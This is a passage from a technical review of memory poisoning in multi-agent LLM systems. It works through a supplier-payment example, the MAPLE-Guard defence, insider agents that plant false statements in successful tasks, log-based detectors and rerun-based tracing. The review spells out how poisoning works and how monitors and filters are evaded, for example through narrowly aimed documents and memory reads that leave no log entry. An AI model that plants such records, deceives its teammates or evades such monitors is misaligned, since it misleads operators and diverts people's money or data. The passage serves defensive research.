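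However, the rule applies only to values from untrusted entries. A value from a single trusted tool needs no second source and no user authorisation. If an attacker changes the backup address in the company's own registry, the monitor finds no untrusted entry at step 2 and allows the transfer. PPMF would block it because it requires a user's confirmation before anything leaves the company. It would also ask for confirmation when the registry was correct, but that seems worthwhile when sending out customer data.

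Asking the user to confirm an action makes its safety depend partly on the user's judgment. If the agent says that the backup provider needs the customer list and the user approves, both systems allow the transfer. Xu and colleagues exclude attacks that trick a user into a genuine confirmation, and they did not study whether users tire of confirming. An honest user's messages can also mislead the agent if the system loses some of them. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) points out that origin labels don't show whether a message is missing, repeated or out of order. If a user says "send the list" and then "wait until Monday", and the system drops the second message, the agent may follow the correctly labelled first message and send the list too early.

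Both systems check actions, so neither prevents false answers. If a user asks where the company sends its backups, the agent may give the attacker's address. Louck reports that this kind of bias remained high under every defence, and proposes showing the source next to the answer. That may help a careful reader, but if someone copies the address into another program, the monitor can't check what happens to it there.

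A statement from a trusted origin can also be false or out of date. A user can mistype an address, and two registries can both be out of date. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) studies cases with no attacker in which memory creates permissions nobody gave. It traces these errors to memory either treating a casual restatement as a new permission or failing to store a real change, such as a withdrawn permission. When a withdrawal isn't stored, the old permission still has a correct origin label because the user did once give it.

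Louck does not cover memory shared between agents, and Xu and colleagues did not test it fully. In the supplier example from the first section, the research agent reads the altered web page and the payments agent pays the invoice. If both wrote to memory through the same monitor, the untrusted label could stay on the account number and block the payment. But if the research agent sends the number in a message, the payments agent's system might label it as coming from a trusted agent, and the web page's label would be lost. Louck suggests linking agents' monitors so that labels can pass between them, but has not built this.

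## How poison spreads from agent to agent

When several agents share a memory store, a poisoned entry can reach agents the attacker never contacted. Any of these agents may repeat the entry's content in its own note, so a later reader finds several notes that agree. According to *Always-On Agents*, jailbreaks and poison spread more easily among agents that share a memory than among agents with separate ones. The survey also describes "memory contagion", in which biased assessments in stored records influenced later agents, with no safe level of contamination.

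*State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) models contamination as a loop in which an agent reads the current state and writes something that changes the state the next agent reads. The paper studies toxic language, but a false account number can spread through the same loop. Poison can also spread without a memory store. Lin and colleagues describe a study of agents whose instructions gave them harmful goals. Some of these agents passed the goals on through shared files after the researchers disabled the memory interface.

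### One web page, three notes

Suppose the company in the supplier example has four agents that share a store. The store already holds one genuine note with the supplier's true account number, A.

1. The research agent reads the altered web page and notes that the supplier's account is B.
2. A purchasing agent finds this note while preparing an order, and writes in its own summary that payment goes to account B.
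3. A bookkeeping agent finds the summary while updating the supplier's file, and records B as the current account.

Only the first step needs an attacker. The others happen as agents do their ordinary work, just as Yang and colleagues observed agents writing poison back to memory. When the payments agent searches the store, it finds one note for A and three for B. The three notes for B have different authors, dates and wording, so a check for duplicate text would probably miss them.

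The Bayesian update from the section on origins shows what this does to the payment. Assume that A and B were equally probable at first, that the genuine note has a reliability of 0.9, and that the other notes have 0.8. The genuine note multiplies the odds on A by 0.9/0.1 = 9. An independent note for B multiplies the odds on B by 0.8/0.2 = 4. A system that treats all the notes as independent therefore calculates

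odds on B = (4 × 4 × 4)/9 ≈ 7.1

This gives B a probability of 88%, and the money goes to the attacker. But the purchasing and bookkeeping agents copied the number without checking it. They would have written B whether it was right or wrong, so their notes are no evidence either way and should each multiply the odds by 1:

odds on B = (4 × 1 × 1)/9 ≈ 0.44

B now has a probability of 31%, and A remains the preferred number.

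An agent that sometimes checks what it copies adds some evidence. Suppose it notices a wrong number with probability c and does not repeat the ones it notices. It repeats a correct number every time and a wrong one with probability 1 − c, so its note multiplies the odds that the number is correct by 1/(1 − c). If it notices one error in ten, the factor is only 1.11. The agent would have to notice three errors in four for its note to count as much as an independent one. An agent that uses memory to avoid repeating a search will presumably check much less often than that.

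Counting each source once would avoid the double count, but the store would have to record which entries each note came from, as MemLineage does. If the purchasing agent's summary loses its link to the research agent's note, the two will look like separate sources for B.

Copying also distorts trust scores. If a Beta model counts agreement with the memory store as a good event, the purchasing and bookkeeping agents get higher scores for repeating the false number.

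### Checking each transfer

A defence that monitors messages between agents would miss this attack, because the research agent never sends the payments agent a message. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE-Guard*, call the connection between them a memory link. A link forms when an agent writes, retrieves, shares or reuses an entry, and memory-link poisoning is harmful influence that travels along such links. MAPLE-Guard checks an entry at four points:

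- When an agent writes the entry, the guard can reject it, quarantine it, add a warning that it is unverified, or store it unchanged.
- When a search returns the entry, the guard can keep it out of the prompt.
- When an agent tries to move the entry from its private memory to the shared one, which the paper calls promotion, the guard can refuse and quarantine it.
- Before another agent reuses a shared entry, the guard checks that the entry is active and that this agent has permission to read it.

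The first three checks use a risk score, which fixed rules calculate without calling a language model:

r = 0.24p + 0.20l + 0.14s + 0.14i + 0.12b + 0.10t + 0.04d + 0.02a

Each signal lies between 0 and 1. The first two describe the entry's origin (p) and its record of transfers between agents and tools (l). Three more detect phrases: claims of past success (s), instructions (i), and wording that ties the entry to a multiple-choice option (b). The others measure signs of a trigger (t), the share of search results that give the same option (d), and distrust of the writer (a). A total score of 0.34 or higher blocks promotion, and 0.48 or higher blocks retrieval. When an entry is written, a score of 0.50 or higher leads to quarantine if the origin or transfer signal is also high. Other rules can block entries with lower scores.

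Under these rules, the research agent's note about account B scores about 0.29 if its origin label is correct. Its origin signal is at the maximum, but its wording is harmless, so the total is too low to block the note anywhere. But a separate rule prevents any entry labeled "external" from being promoted, so the note stays in the research agent's private memory and the purchasing agent never finds it. If the note loses that label, the rule no longer applies and the score drops to almost zero.

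The signal d treats agreement as suspicious, whereas the naive Bayesian count treats it as confirmation. But d adds at most 0.02 to the score, and it recognises only answers with the letters A to E, so it would not pick up three notes that give the same bank account.

### Use, persistence and spread

Xiong and colleagues measure separately whether poison enters a prompt, whether it survives in the store, and how many agents it reaches. Suppose an attacker has stored 10 poisoned entries, 8 of which are still active after a quiet period. Searches then find 5 of them, the guard lets 1 through, and that entry enters the prompts of 2 of the 5 honest agents. (These counts are invented.)

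| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Poisoned entries that enter a prompt, out of those a search finds | 1 of 5, or 20% |
| Persistence | Poisoned entries still active after a quiet period, out of those stored | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| Spread | Honest agents with at least one poisoned entry in their prompts | 2 of 5, or 40% |

The distinction is useful because a filter at retrieval can keep use low while many poisoned entries remain in the store. If someone later loosens the filter or connects an agent that bypasses it, agents can retrieve those entries. The paper shows use and spread only in a bar chart for one benchmark, where MAPLE-Guard reduced both, and gives no results for persistence.

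Its main results use two other measures. The damage rate is the share of honest agents' final answers that were wrong after the agent had retrieved poison. Task success is the share of tasks in which at least half of the honest agents answered correctly (more than half on CSQA and InjecAgent). Eight agents, three of them malicious, worked through 200 tasks over three rounds. The table gives results with no defence, with PIGuard (a classifier that screens retrieved entries for prompt injection) and with MAPLE-Guard, in that order.

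| Benchmark | Damage rate, Qwen3.5-122B | Damage rate, Gemma 4 31B | Task success, Qwen3.5-122B | Task success, Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 51% / 23% / 0.3% | 75% / 56% / 6% | 47% / 72% / 90% | 22% / 15% / 56% |
| LongMemEval, user histories | 38% / 6% / 0.9% | 68% / 4% / 0.7% | 54% / 79% / 74% | 38% / 55% / 42% |
| AppWorld, choice of action | 35% / 0.7% / 0.2% | 69% / 0.3% / 0% | 43% / 99% / 99.8% | 24% / 25% / 95% |
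| CSQA, common sense | 38% / 11% / 24% | 29% / 23% / 22% | 68% / 50% / 80% | 75% / 79% / 79% |
| InjecAgent, tool use | 21% / 6% / 5% | 84% / 32% / 56% | 80% / 96% / 98% | 15% / 61% / 33% |

MAPLE-Guard had a lower damage rate than PIGuard in eight of the ten comparisons, but it did much worse on InjecAgent with Gemma. On MMLU, six defences that monitor only messages reduced damage on Qwen from 51% to between 6% and 11%. On Gemma, damage was between 74% and 88% with these defences, compared with 75% without a defence.

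In another test, with randomly connected agents and no defence, the damage rate on MMLU with Gemma rose from 45% in the first round to 58% in the second and 71% in the third. The rise is consistent with agents continuing to retrieve and repeat poison, though Xiong and colleagues caution that it doesn't prove that cause. With Qwen, the rate stayed between 8% and 10%.

On LongMemEval, removing the promotion check raised damage from 0.9% to 14.5%, more than removing any other check. In a separate comparison on AppWorld with Gemma, a version that acted only at retrieval allowed 21.6% damage, compared with 0.1% for the full system. These results support checking entries before they reach the shared store, but the evidence is limited because each version had only one run per network layout. Damage for the retrieval-only version ranged from 2.5% to 52.5% across layouts.

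### What MAPLE-Guard costs and assumes

Without an attack, MAPLE-Guard reduced task success by at most 1.5 percentage points and sometimes raised it. In an audit of five tasks from each of two benchmarks, runs with MAPLE-Guard used 28% fewer tokens than undefended runs on one benchmark and 35% fewer on the other, presumably because less memory text entered the prompts. Xiong and colleagues do not report how MAPLE-Guard affects running time.

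The system also needs feedback on whether the agents' answers are correct. After each task, it raises the trust of every entry the agents used by 0.03 if the answer was right and lowers it by 0.05 if the answer was wrong. In the main experiments, this feedback came from the benchmark's answer key. When the researchers removed it in the AppWorld comparison, task success fell from 88.4% to 67.7% and damage rose from 0.1% to 16.3%. Companies rarely have an answer key for their agents' work, so their results will probably be closer to those without feedback.

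The benefit was also much smaller in larger teams. With 30 agents, the final damage rate was 26.5% without the guard and 23.2% with it. With 50 agents, the rates were 24.3% and 21.8%. These are reductions of only about a tenth, though Xiong and colleagues present them as continued protection. They kept the proportion of attackers constant, so the larger teams also contained more attackers.

The attackers in these tests did not know about the guard, and the researchers assumed that its metadata was correct. In the CSQA test, the software based some of the starting trust values on which agents were attackers, information a real guard wouldn't have.

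### An insider who solves the task

An attacker can exploit feedback from task outcomes by making sure that the task succeeds. Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested a malicious team member that gives correct answers but adds a false statement about a question the team will face later. It presents the statement as applying only to that later question, so the current task isn't disturbed. The team succeeds, and the system stores the whole discussion, including the false statement, as an example to learn from.

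In the experiment, three agents discussed each multiple-choice question for two rounds and decided by majority vote. After each correct answer, the system saved the transcript, and before each new question it showed the agents the three most similar transcripts. The attacker knew the later question in advance and wanted the agents to choose a particular wrong answer. It had no direct access to the memory, but it could plant its statement in up to three of the ten tasks before that question.

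The table gives the share of later questions on which the team switched to the attacker's answer, out of those it answered correctly without an attack. The first figure is for GPT-5.4 nano and the second for Gemma 4 31B.

| Benchmark | False claim made only in the later discussion | Planted record, attacker absent later | Planted record, attacker refers to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning | 3.6% / 2.4% | 22.9% / 48.8% | 32.5% / 87.8% |
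| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 18.1% / 2.1% | 60.2% / 50.0% | 79.5% / 92.6% |
| MedMCQA, medicine | 11.9% / 7.6% | 49.3% / 64.6% | 79.1% / 89.9% |

The agents mostly rejected the false claim when a teammate made it in front of them, but often accepted it from memory. In one case, an honest agent correctly calculated a price of $4,210.78 and then chose $4,738.42 because that figure was in a stored record. On Gemma, honest agents that had retrieved planted records assigned an average probability of 0.61 to the wrong answer before the attacker had said anything.

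Part of this credibility came from the system's own prompt, which described each transcript as included because the team had reached a verified successful outcome. That description was true of the team's answer but not of everything in the transcript. Ahn and Chang did not test whether a more cautious description would weaken the attack, although the wording would be easy to change.

The memory was also very small. With only ten earlier tasks, an attacker who picked three at random would have a 71% chance of including one of the three most similar to the later question:

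1 − (7 × 6 × 5)/(10 × 9 × 8) ≈ 0.71

The attacker raised this to 96% on GPT-5.4 nano by choosing tasks on related subjects. A planted record would compete with far more records in a store of thousands. Few real attackers would know the exact wording of a future question, though many could guess its subject.

### Two partial defences

Ahn and Chang repeated the attack with G-Memory, a memory system that organises past tasks and extracts general lessons from them. With the attacker present for the later question, the success rate fell to between 22% and 40% on GPT-5.4 nano and to about 50% on Gemma. On GPT-5.4 nano, it fell mainly because planted records reached the agents in 51 to 58% of cases instead of 87 to 100%. G-Memory shows agents one full transcript instead of three, so some of this protection may come from retrieving less.

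A stronger model, GPT-5.4 mini, also audited the transcripts for signs that an agent was undermining the team. An attack counted as stopped if the auditor flagged any of the planting tasks or the final one. With the basic memory on GPT-5.4 nano, the audit reduced attack success from 32.5% to 15.7% on MMLU-Pro, from 79.5% to 45.8% on TruthfulQA, and from 79.1% to 67.2% on MedMCQA.

The auditor flagged at least one planting transcript in 28% of the MMLU-Pro cases, 34% of the TruthfulQA cases and 3% of the MedMCQA cases, where a false claim is hard to recognise without medical knowledge. These figures overstate how well an auditor would protect the store, because many of the flags came only at the final question. Ahn and Chang ran the auditor only on attacked tasks, so its false positive rate is unknown.

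### Why task success fails as a trust signal

A success is evidence against poison only if poisoned tasks succeed less often than clean ones:

odds of poison after a success = prior odds × P(success if poisoned) / P(success if clean)

In this attack, knowing that a task succeeded barely helps to tell whether its record contains poison, because the planted text evidently did little to lower the success rate. With the basic memory on GPT-5.4 nano, the team solved at least one of the three planting tasks in 98.8% of the MMLU-Pro cases. That is close to the 99.5% (1 − 0.17³) expected if each task had an independent 83% chance of success, which was the team's accuracy on the later questions without an attack.

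If trust were scored by task success, the attacker's score would even rise. In a Beta model that starts at 0.667, three successful tasks with planted statements raise the attacker's trust score to 5/6, or 0.83. This attacker earns trust and plants poison in the same tasks, unlike a sleeper agent.

MAPLE-Guard may have the same weakness, because a task's success helps its record get into shared memory. In its AppWorld tests, a new record starts with a trust value of 0.78 if the task succeeded and 0.42 if it failed, and promotion requires at least 0.62. The guard's phrase rules might still catch the planted statement, but Ahn and Chang did not test their attack against MAPLE-Guard. They recommend checking individual contributions before storing them, instead of relying on the team's result. Like the text screens, this requires someone or something to know whether each statement is true.

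### Contamination in a four-stage pipeline

Poison can also spread when each agent passes its work directly to the next. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) tested a pipeline of a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator. Contamination, meaning false facts or unwanted preferences and instructions, entered at the planner. In the 100 of 300 runs that had no defence, contamination rose from 40% to 75% along the pipeline.

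The share of clean outputs fell from 60% to 25% over three handovers. If the rate was steady and no agent corrected an earlier error, each handover contaminated about a quarter of the outputs that were still clean. An agent can presumably pick up the injected content from the shared state even when the previous agent's output looks clean. The last agent was called a "validator", but it evidently was not an effective check.

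Wang then added validation at each boundary between agents, which blocked all contamination of the final output. The validator compared each agent's work with reference outputs that Wang had produced before the contamination. Wang calls this result an upper bound, because a working system would rarely have such references.

A more practical check is to pass the output to a separate model call that does not include the contaminated context. In tests of individual responses on eight models, this reduced contamination by 20 to 79% (median 36.5%). Asking a model to check itself within the same context was unreliable. This reduced contamination from 100% to 55% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and made no difference on GPT-4o mini. On Claude Sonnet 4, contamination rose from 70% to 80%, a difference of only two runs at 20 runs per condition.

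The type of contamination also matters. Llama 3.1 8B rejected the false claim that Lyon is the capital of France every time, but it still followed injected preferences and instructions ten turns later in every test. But two Qwen models kept repeating false facts.

### One model in every role

None of these experiments used a team of different models doing real work. Wang's pipeline used a single model, GPT-4o mini, in four successive roles. The agents in Xiong et al. and in Ahn and Chang exchanged messages and shared a memory, which is closer to real collaboration, but every agent in a team ran on the same model and the tasks came from benchmarks.

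Testing teams made of copies of one model could exaggerate the spread of poison, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. On MMLU-Pro, the insider attack with the attacker present succeeded 32.5% of the time on GPT-5.4 nano and 87.8% on Gemma. In a mixed team, an agent on the more resistant model might dispute a planted record that the others accept. It might instead give in to the majority, or write a summary that repeats the false answer.

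## Detecting poison in use and tracing it to its entry

When a poisoned entry passes every check on its text, writer and origin, the remaining evidence is how agents act on it. Agent software usually logs tool calls, so an operator can see each memory read, email and payment in order. If poisoned sessions had a characteristic order of steps, a detector could recognise them without reading any entry, so harmless wording would not hide the attack. After a harmful action, investigators can rerun the session with parts of the memory removed to find the entry that caused it.

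### A memory read followed by an email

In *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, Leong (2026) looked for such an order in a delayed attack. An agent reads a document that resembles a compliance rule and saves the document's instruction to copy emails to an outside address. In a later session, the agent sends an email and copies the attacker. In the test system, one tool lists only the names of stored facts, and a second returns the content of a single fact. The attacker's address is in the content, so the agent has to call the second tool before sending the email. In the first version of the paper, Leong called this order an invariant and argued that an attacker cannot avoid it without breaking the attack.

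The data came from 2,520 runs on nine open models, with six defences and with none. The attack succeeded in 1,919 runs and failed in 601. A one-line rule, which flags any session where a memory read comes before an email, caught 97.9% of the successful attacks and flagged 6.7% of the failed ones. A classifier that used 19 features of the log, such as the number of calls to each tool, had an AUROC of 0.990. Leong recommended running a version of it live to block attacks before the email goes out.

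This test was easier than it appears. All 601 comparison sessions had poisoned memories, and none represented ordinary work. The paper's averages also imply that about 60% of them contained no email, so the rule could not have flagged them. Leong later found that the 2,520 sessions produced only 22 different combinations of the 19 features. A table listing the usual outcome for each combination did as well as the classifier. When the test sessions had combinations absent from the training data, accuracy fell to 76%, the same as calling every session an attack.

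### The same order in ordinary work

In July 2026 a second version added a test on 4,360 harmless sessions with 13 models. Leong had preregistered the test, recording the hypothesis and method before collecting the data. The memories held only facts such as meeting times and deadlines, and the agent had to look up what it needed and email its team. The detector flagged all 1,673 sessions in which the agent read a fact before sending, and 1.5% of the other 2,687.

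That is a false positive rate of about 39% overall. Since the classifier caught 98% of attacks, an alarm multiplies the odds of poisoning by only 0.98/0.39, or about 2.5. If one session in 1,000 is an attack, about one alarm in 400 is correct.

The false alarm rate was 0% with no stored facts, 58% with one, 46% with three and 52% with five. Leong had expected the rate to increase with the number of facts, but a single read was enough to trigger the detector. The choice of model made much more difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models usually consulted memory before writing, and the detector flagged 76 to 100% of their sessions. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 sent their emails without looking anything up and caused no false alarms. The detector therefore flags agents for checking memory before they write, which operators generally want them to do.

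The second version recommended keeping the signature as a first filter, then checking whether the email was going outside the company. This separated attacks from harmless emails perfectly, but only because every harmless email in the test went to a colleague and every attack went to an outsider. A later version, with a new title about the limits of observability, reports that the recipient check flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside parties. Leong withdrew the recommendation and now describes the standalone detector as falsified.

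Leong reports no exception to this order in 289 successful attacks. If agents can reach stored facts only through a logged tool, the absence of a memory read is therefore good evidence against an attack of this type. A read by itself is weak evidence of an attack. In the supplier example, the payments agent has to look up an account number before it pays any invoice, and the log looks the same whether the number is true or false.

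### Memory that loads without a logged read

For coverage, Leong requires every route by which a stored entry can reach an action to pass through at least one logged read. In graph terms, the logged reads must form a cut. Many memory systems don't meet this condition because their software searches the store itself and puts the results in the prompt before the model starts work. The agent makes no tool call, so the log contains no read.

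Dash and colleagues tested two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES. OpenClaw would leave a logged read for each memory search, but HERMES would not, since it loads its memory automatically.

In several of Leong's experiments, reads were missing from the log or misleading. One defence removed the tool for reading facts, but the model QwQ-32B found the attacker's address by searching documents, and the classifier missed 31 of the 40 successful attacks. In a recreation of MINJA, where the software retrieves entries by embedding similarity, the log showed no read of the poisoned entry in any of 141 cases. In a third test, the software inserted the attacker's rule directly into the prompt, and in 12 of the 40 successful attacks the agent also looked up an unrelated harmless fact before sending the email. Those 12 logs showed the expected order of a read followed by an email, but an investigator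 who relied on it would have blamed the harmless fact.

A log that doesn't show the poison being read may still show it being saved. A classifier trained without features about memory reads caught 24 of 28 attacks in which the agent saved the poison and then sent an email, while the full classifier caught none. But the reduced classifier also flagged 73.7% of the harmless sessions, so its alarms are weak evidence of an attack.

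Operators can make hidden reads visible by logging every automatic search and the entries it returned. Investigators could then see which entries were in the prompt before the harmful action. They would have to run the session again to find out which entries the agent acted on.

### Rerunning a session without an entry

In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) study an attack in which someone uploads a document to a store shared by three reporting agents. The document looks like company policy and requires reports to include customer numbers, which the real rules forbid. AprielGuard, a classifier trained partly on examples of memory poisoning, never flagged these documents in 508 checks.

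A company that discovers the leaked numbers may conclude that the model is faulty and retrain it, which leaves the document in the store. To measure this risk, the researchers tested three automated methods for finding the cause of an agent's failure on 64 harmful runs. One method attributed the failure to the model in every run, one attributed it to the memory in half the runs, and one classified every run as ambiguous. The abstract reports only the first result, as if it applied to attribution in general.

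The paper also offers a proof that auditing a model cannot distinguish a poisoned memory from a faulty model. The proof assumes that nothing in the retrieved text reveals the planted policy, so it does not apply to an investigator who reads that text. The agents' reasoning could also have helped an investigator. With gpt-oss-20b, whose reasoning is visible, the agents cited the planted document as their authority in 59 of 65 cases.

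The researchers' own method, Counterfactual Composition Testing, ignores what the entries say:

1. Run the agents three times with the full memory. If fewer than two runs show the violation, stop.
2. Sort the entries by how often searches return them.
3. Remove the first entry and run the agents three more times. If fewer than two runs show the violation, name that entry as the cause.
4. Otherwise, put the entry back and try the next one.

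The method found the planted document in 21 of 25 attack scenarios. The published rate of 87.5% (21 of 24) excludes one of the other four scenarios, in which the violation did not recur. The method raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios, but with so few scenarios the true false-alarm rate could still be about 20%. Harmless scenarios are also an easy test, because the procedure stops at step 1 if there is no violation to explain.

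RAGForensics, an earlier tracing tool that judges documents by their content, found none of the 25. The comparison was one-sided because the researchers had chosen documents that pass content checks. They also report that A-MemGuard flagged 7 of 14 planted documents and 8 of 10 genuine policies.

The published figures come from the sixth run of the experiment. Between runs, the researchers changed the number of repetitions for some models and replaced one document. These changes probably made little difference, because across all six runs the method traced 76 to 84% of the 25 attacks and never raised more than one false alarm.

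The order of testing may matter more. The planted documents matched the queries of all three agents, so they were near the top of the list and the method reached them early. A false account number that only one request retrieves would be near the bottom, after perhaps hundreds of harmless entries. Each of those costs three runs and can be blamed by chance. Suppose an attack succeeds in 80% of runs. The probability that at least two of three runs show it is

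3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ ≈ 0.90

Removing a harmless entry therefore appears to stop the attack about 10% of the time. If the method tests ten harmless entries before the poisoned one, it has about a 67% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of them. Nine runs per entry would reduce this to about 18%, but would triple the number of runs. Testing only the entries that the harmful session retrieved would reduce both the false positives and the number of runs, but it requires a log of automatic searches.

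The reruns also need a test copy of the company's tools, so that a repeated payment doesn't send real money.

### When two entries cause the harm

The method removes one entry at a time and stops at the first success. Suppose a payments agent pays a supplier's invoice to an attacker's account, B, after retrieving four entries:

- Entry 1 gives the supplier's true account, A.
- Entry 2 says that a firm called Northgate now collects the supplier's payments.
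- Entry 3 says that Northgate's account is B.
- Entry 4 lists the supplier's delivery days.

The harm requires both entry 2, which gives the agent a reason to pay Northgate, and entry 3, which supplies the account number. The method uses three runs to confirm the harm, three without entry 1, and three without entry 2. Removing entry 2 stops the harm, so the method identifies entry 2 after nine runs and leaves entry 3 in the store. Entry 3 will cause the same harm if the attacker plants another note about Northgate. Testing all four entries would take 15 runs and show that removing either entry 2 or entry 3 stops the payment.

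Suppose instead that entry 2 lists the supplier's account as B, and entry 3 is another agent's copy of entry 2. Either entry alone is enough to mislead the payments agent, which follows the newest note.

| Entries removed | Northgate pair | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pays B | Pays B |
| 1 | Pays B | Pays B |
| 2 | Does not pay B | Pays B |
| 3 | Does not pay B | Pays B |
| 4 | Pays B | Pays B |
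| 2 and 3 | Does not pay B | Does not pay B |

With two copies, the method uses 15 runs and finds no cause, so investigators would have to remove entries in pairs. Taking the pairs in order, they would reach entries 2 and 3 on the fourth attempt, after 12 more runs, or 27 in total. Testing all six pairs would bring the total to 33. With 15 retrieved entries there are 105 pairs, and testing them all would bring the total to 3 × (1 + 15 + 105) = 363 runs.

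It often takes fewer runs to also test each entry alone, with all the others removed. In the second case, entries 2 and 3 each lead to a payment to B, so this test identifies both. For 15 entries, removing each entry in turn and testing each one alone takes 3 × (1 + 15 + 15) = 93 runs in total. These tests would still miss some attacks, such as one that plants two copies of each half of the Northgate pair.

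Ahad and colleagues propose removing entries in combination but did not test this. They note that in the worst case the number of combinations doubles with each added entry. The *MemIncept* attack already plants sets of entries that mislead an agent only together. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) also runs agents on subsets of their context, as a secondary way to locate what influenced a decision.

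### Can an attacker hide by aiming more narrowly?

Rerunning sessions takes too much computation to do constantly, so Ahad and colleagues add a monitor that looks for entries returned for unusually varied queries. It scores each entry by averaging over all pairs of query types. A pair contributes the cosine distance between its two queries if the entry is returned for both, and zero otherwise. With three query types at a distance of 0.5 from one another, an entry returned for all three scores 0.5, and one returned for a single type scores zero.

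The monitor separated all 18 planted documents from the 8 harmless ones, which all scored zero. The planted documents scored between 1.48 and 1.54, but the formula as printed cannot give more than 1.5 for three queries. The researchers may have summed the three distances instead of averaging them, which would not affect the ranking. However, eight harmless documents are too few to show how the monitor would score a company glossary or a style guide, which many kinds of query might return.

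The paper claims that an attacker cannot evade the monitor without weakening the attack. The researchers rewrote five planted documents in five ways each, for example by aiming them at one agent. Of the 25 versions, 11 fell below the monitor's threshold, and all 11 stopped working. Versions whose scores fell more also tended to lose more of their attack success (r = 0.86).

A weaker form of this claim is convincing, because a document that fewer agents retrieve can mislead fewer agents. But the paper's test documents include several that only two of the three agents retrieved. These would presumably score below the threshold, yet each raised the share of outputs with a violation by 33 percentage points. The theorem shows only that narrowing a document doesn't make the attack stronger. An attacker who wants to redirect one supplier's payments needs to mislead only the payments agent and loses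 nothing by targeting that agent alone. Ahad and colleagues also acknowledge that several narrow documents, one for each agent, would evade the monitor.

Their third defence tries to block the attack at retrieval. It labels uploaded documents "external", keeps the label in the store, and deletes phrases such as "must include the customer ID field" when a search returns the document. In a later session, this blocked 107 of 110 attacks (97.3%), while FIDES, whose labels are lost when a session ends, blocked 9.

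A separate breakdown is much less favourable. The defence blocked all 24 attacks on financial reports and 13 of 15 on health records with Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, but only 1 of 16 on health records with Mistral-7B and gpt-oss-20b. The paper does not explain how these failures fit with the 97.3%. The researchers acknowledge that rewording the instruction could also defeat the phrase filter. A false account number contains no such phrase for the filter to delete.

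### Removing the entry and what came from it

In three of the four attacks that the tracing method failed to solve, the violation continued after the researchers removed the planted document. All three involved gpt-oss-20b and health records. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to the model, in which medical vocabulary from earlier outputs triggers the inclusion of patient numbers. The agents also wrote those outputs back to the shared store after each session, and some of them may have followed the planted policy, which could also explain why the violation continued.

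Such outputs can accumulate quickly. In a simulation with 56 document-model combinations, the share of outputs without a violation fell to 19% of its starting level by the fifth session and was still at that level in the twentieth.

In the supplier example, deleting the research agent's note leaves the purchasing agent's summary and the bookkeeping agent's record, which both give account B. A derivation record, like the graph in MemLineage, links these to the original note. A repair could then work as follows:

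1. Quarantine the note and everything derived from it, so that no search returns them. Quarantine is safer than deletion because investigators can reverse it and still have the evidence.
2. Rebuild the useful parts from other sources. The bookkeeping record may also hold the supplier's phone number, which came from a different entry.
3. Repeat the payment request in a test environment. If the agent still chooses account B, the derivation record has missed a copy.
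4. Follow the record back to the web page and block it. Otherwise, the research agent may save the same number on its next visit.

The number of entries to quarantine depends on how the software records which entries a note came from. Suppose it counts every entry in the prompt as a parent of the new note, and each entry is in the prompt when four later notes are written. After three rounds, one poisoned entry has 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 descendants, though most may contain nothing from it. Weighting parents by their estimated influence gives a shorter list, but if an estimate is too low, a copy of the poison can remain in the store.

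Without a derivation record, investigators can search the store for the account number. This takes little effort and will find exact copies, but it would miss a paraphrased instruction. Origin labels are a poor substitute for the record because summaries can omit them. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own system.

The study of simulated robots described earlier measured detection and repair only in combination, so the contribution of repair to its results is unclear.

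If the purchasing and bookkeeping agents gained trust by repeating the false number, their trust scores need correcting too. Recalculating the scores requires a log of which entries led to each reward.
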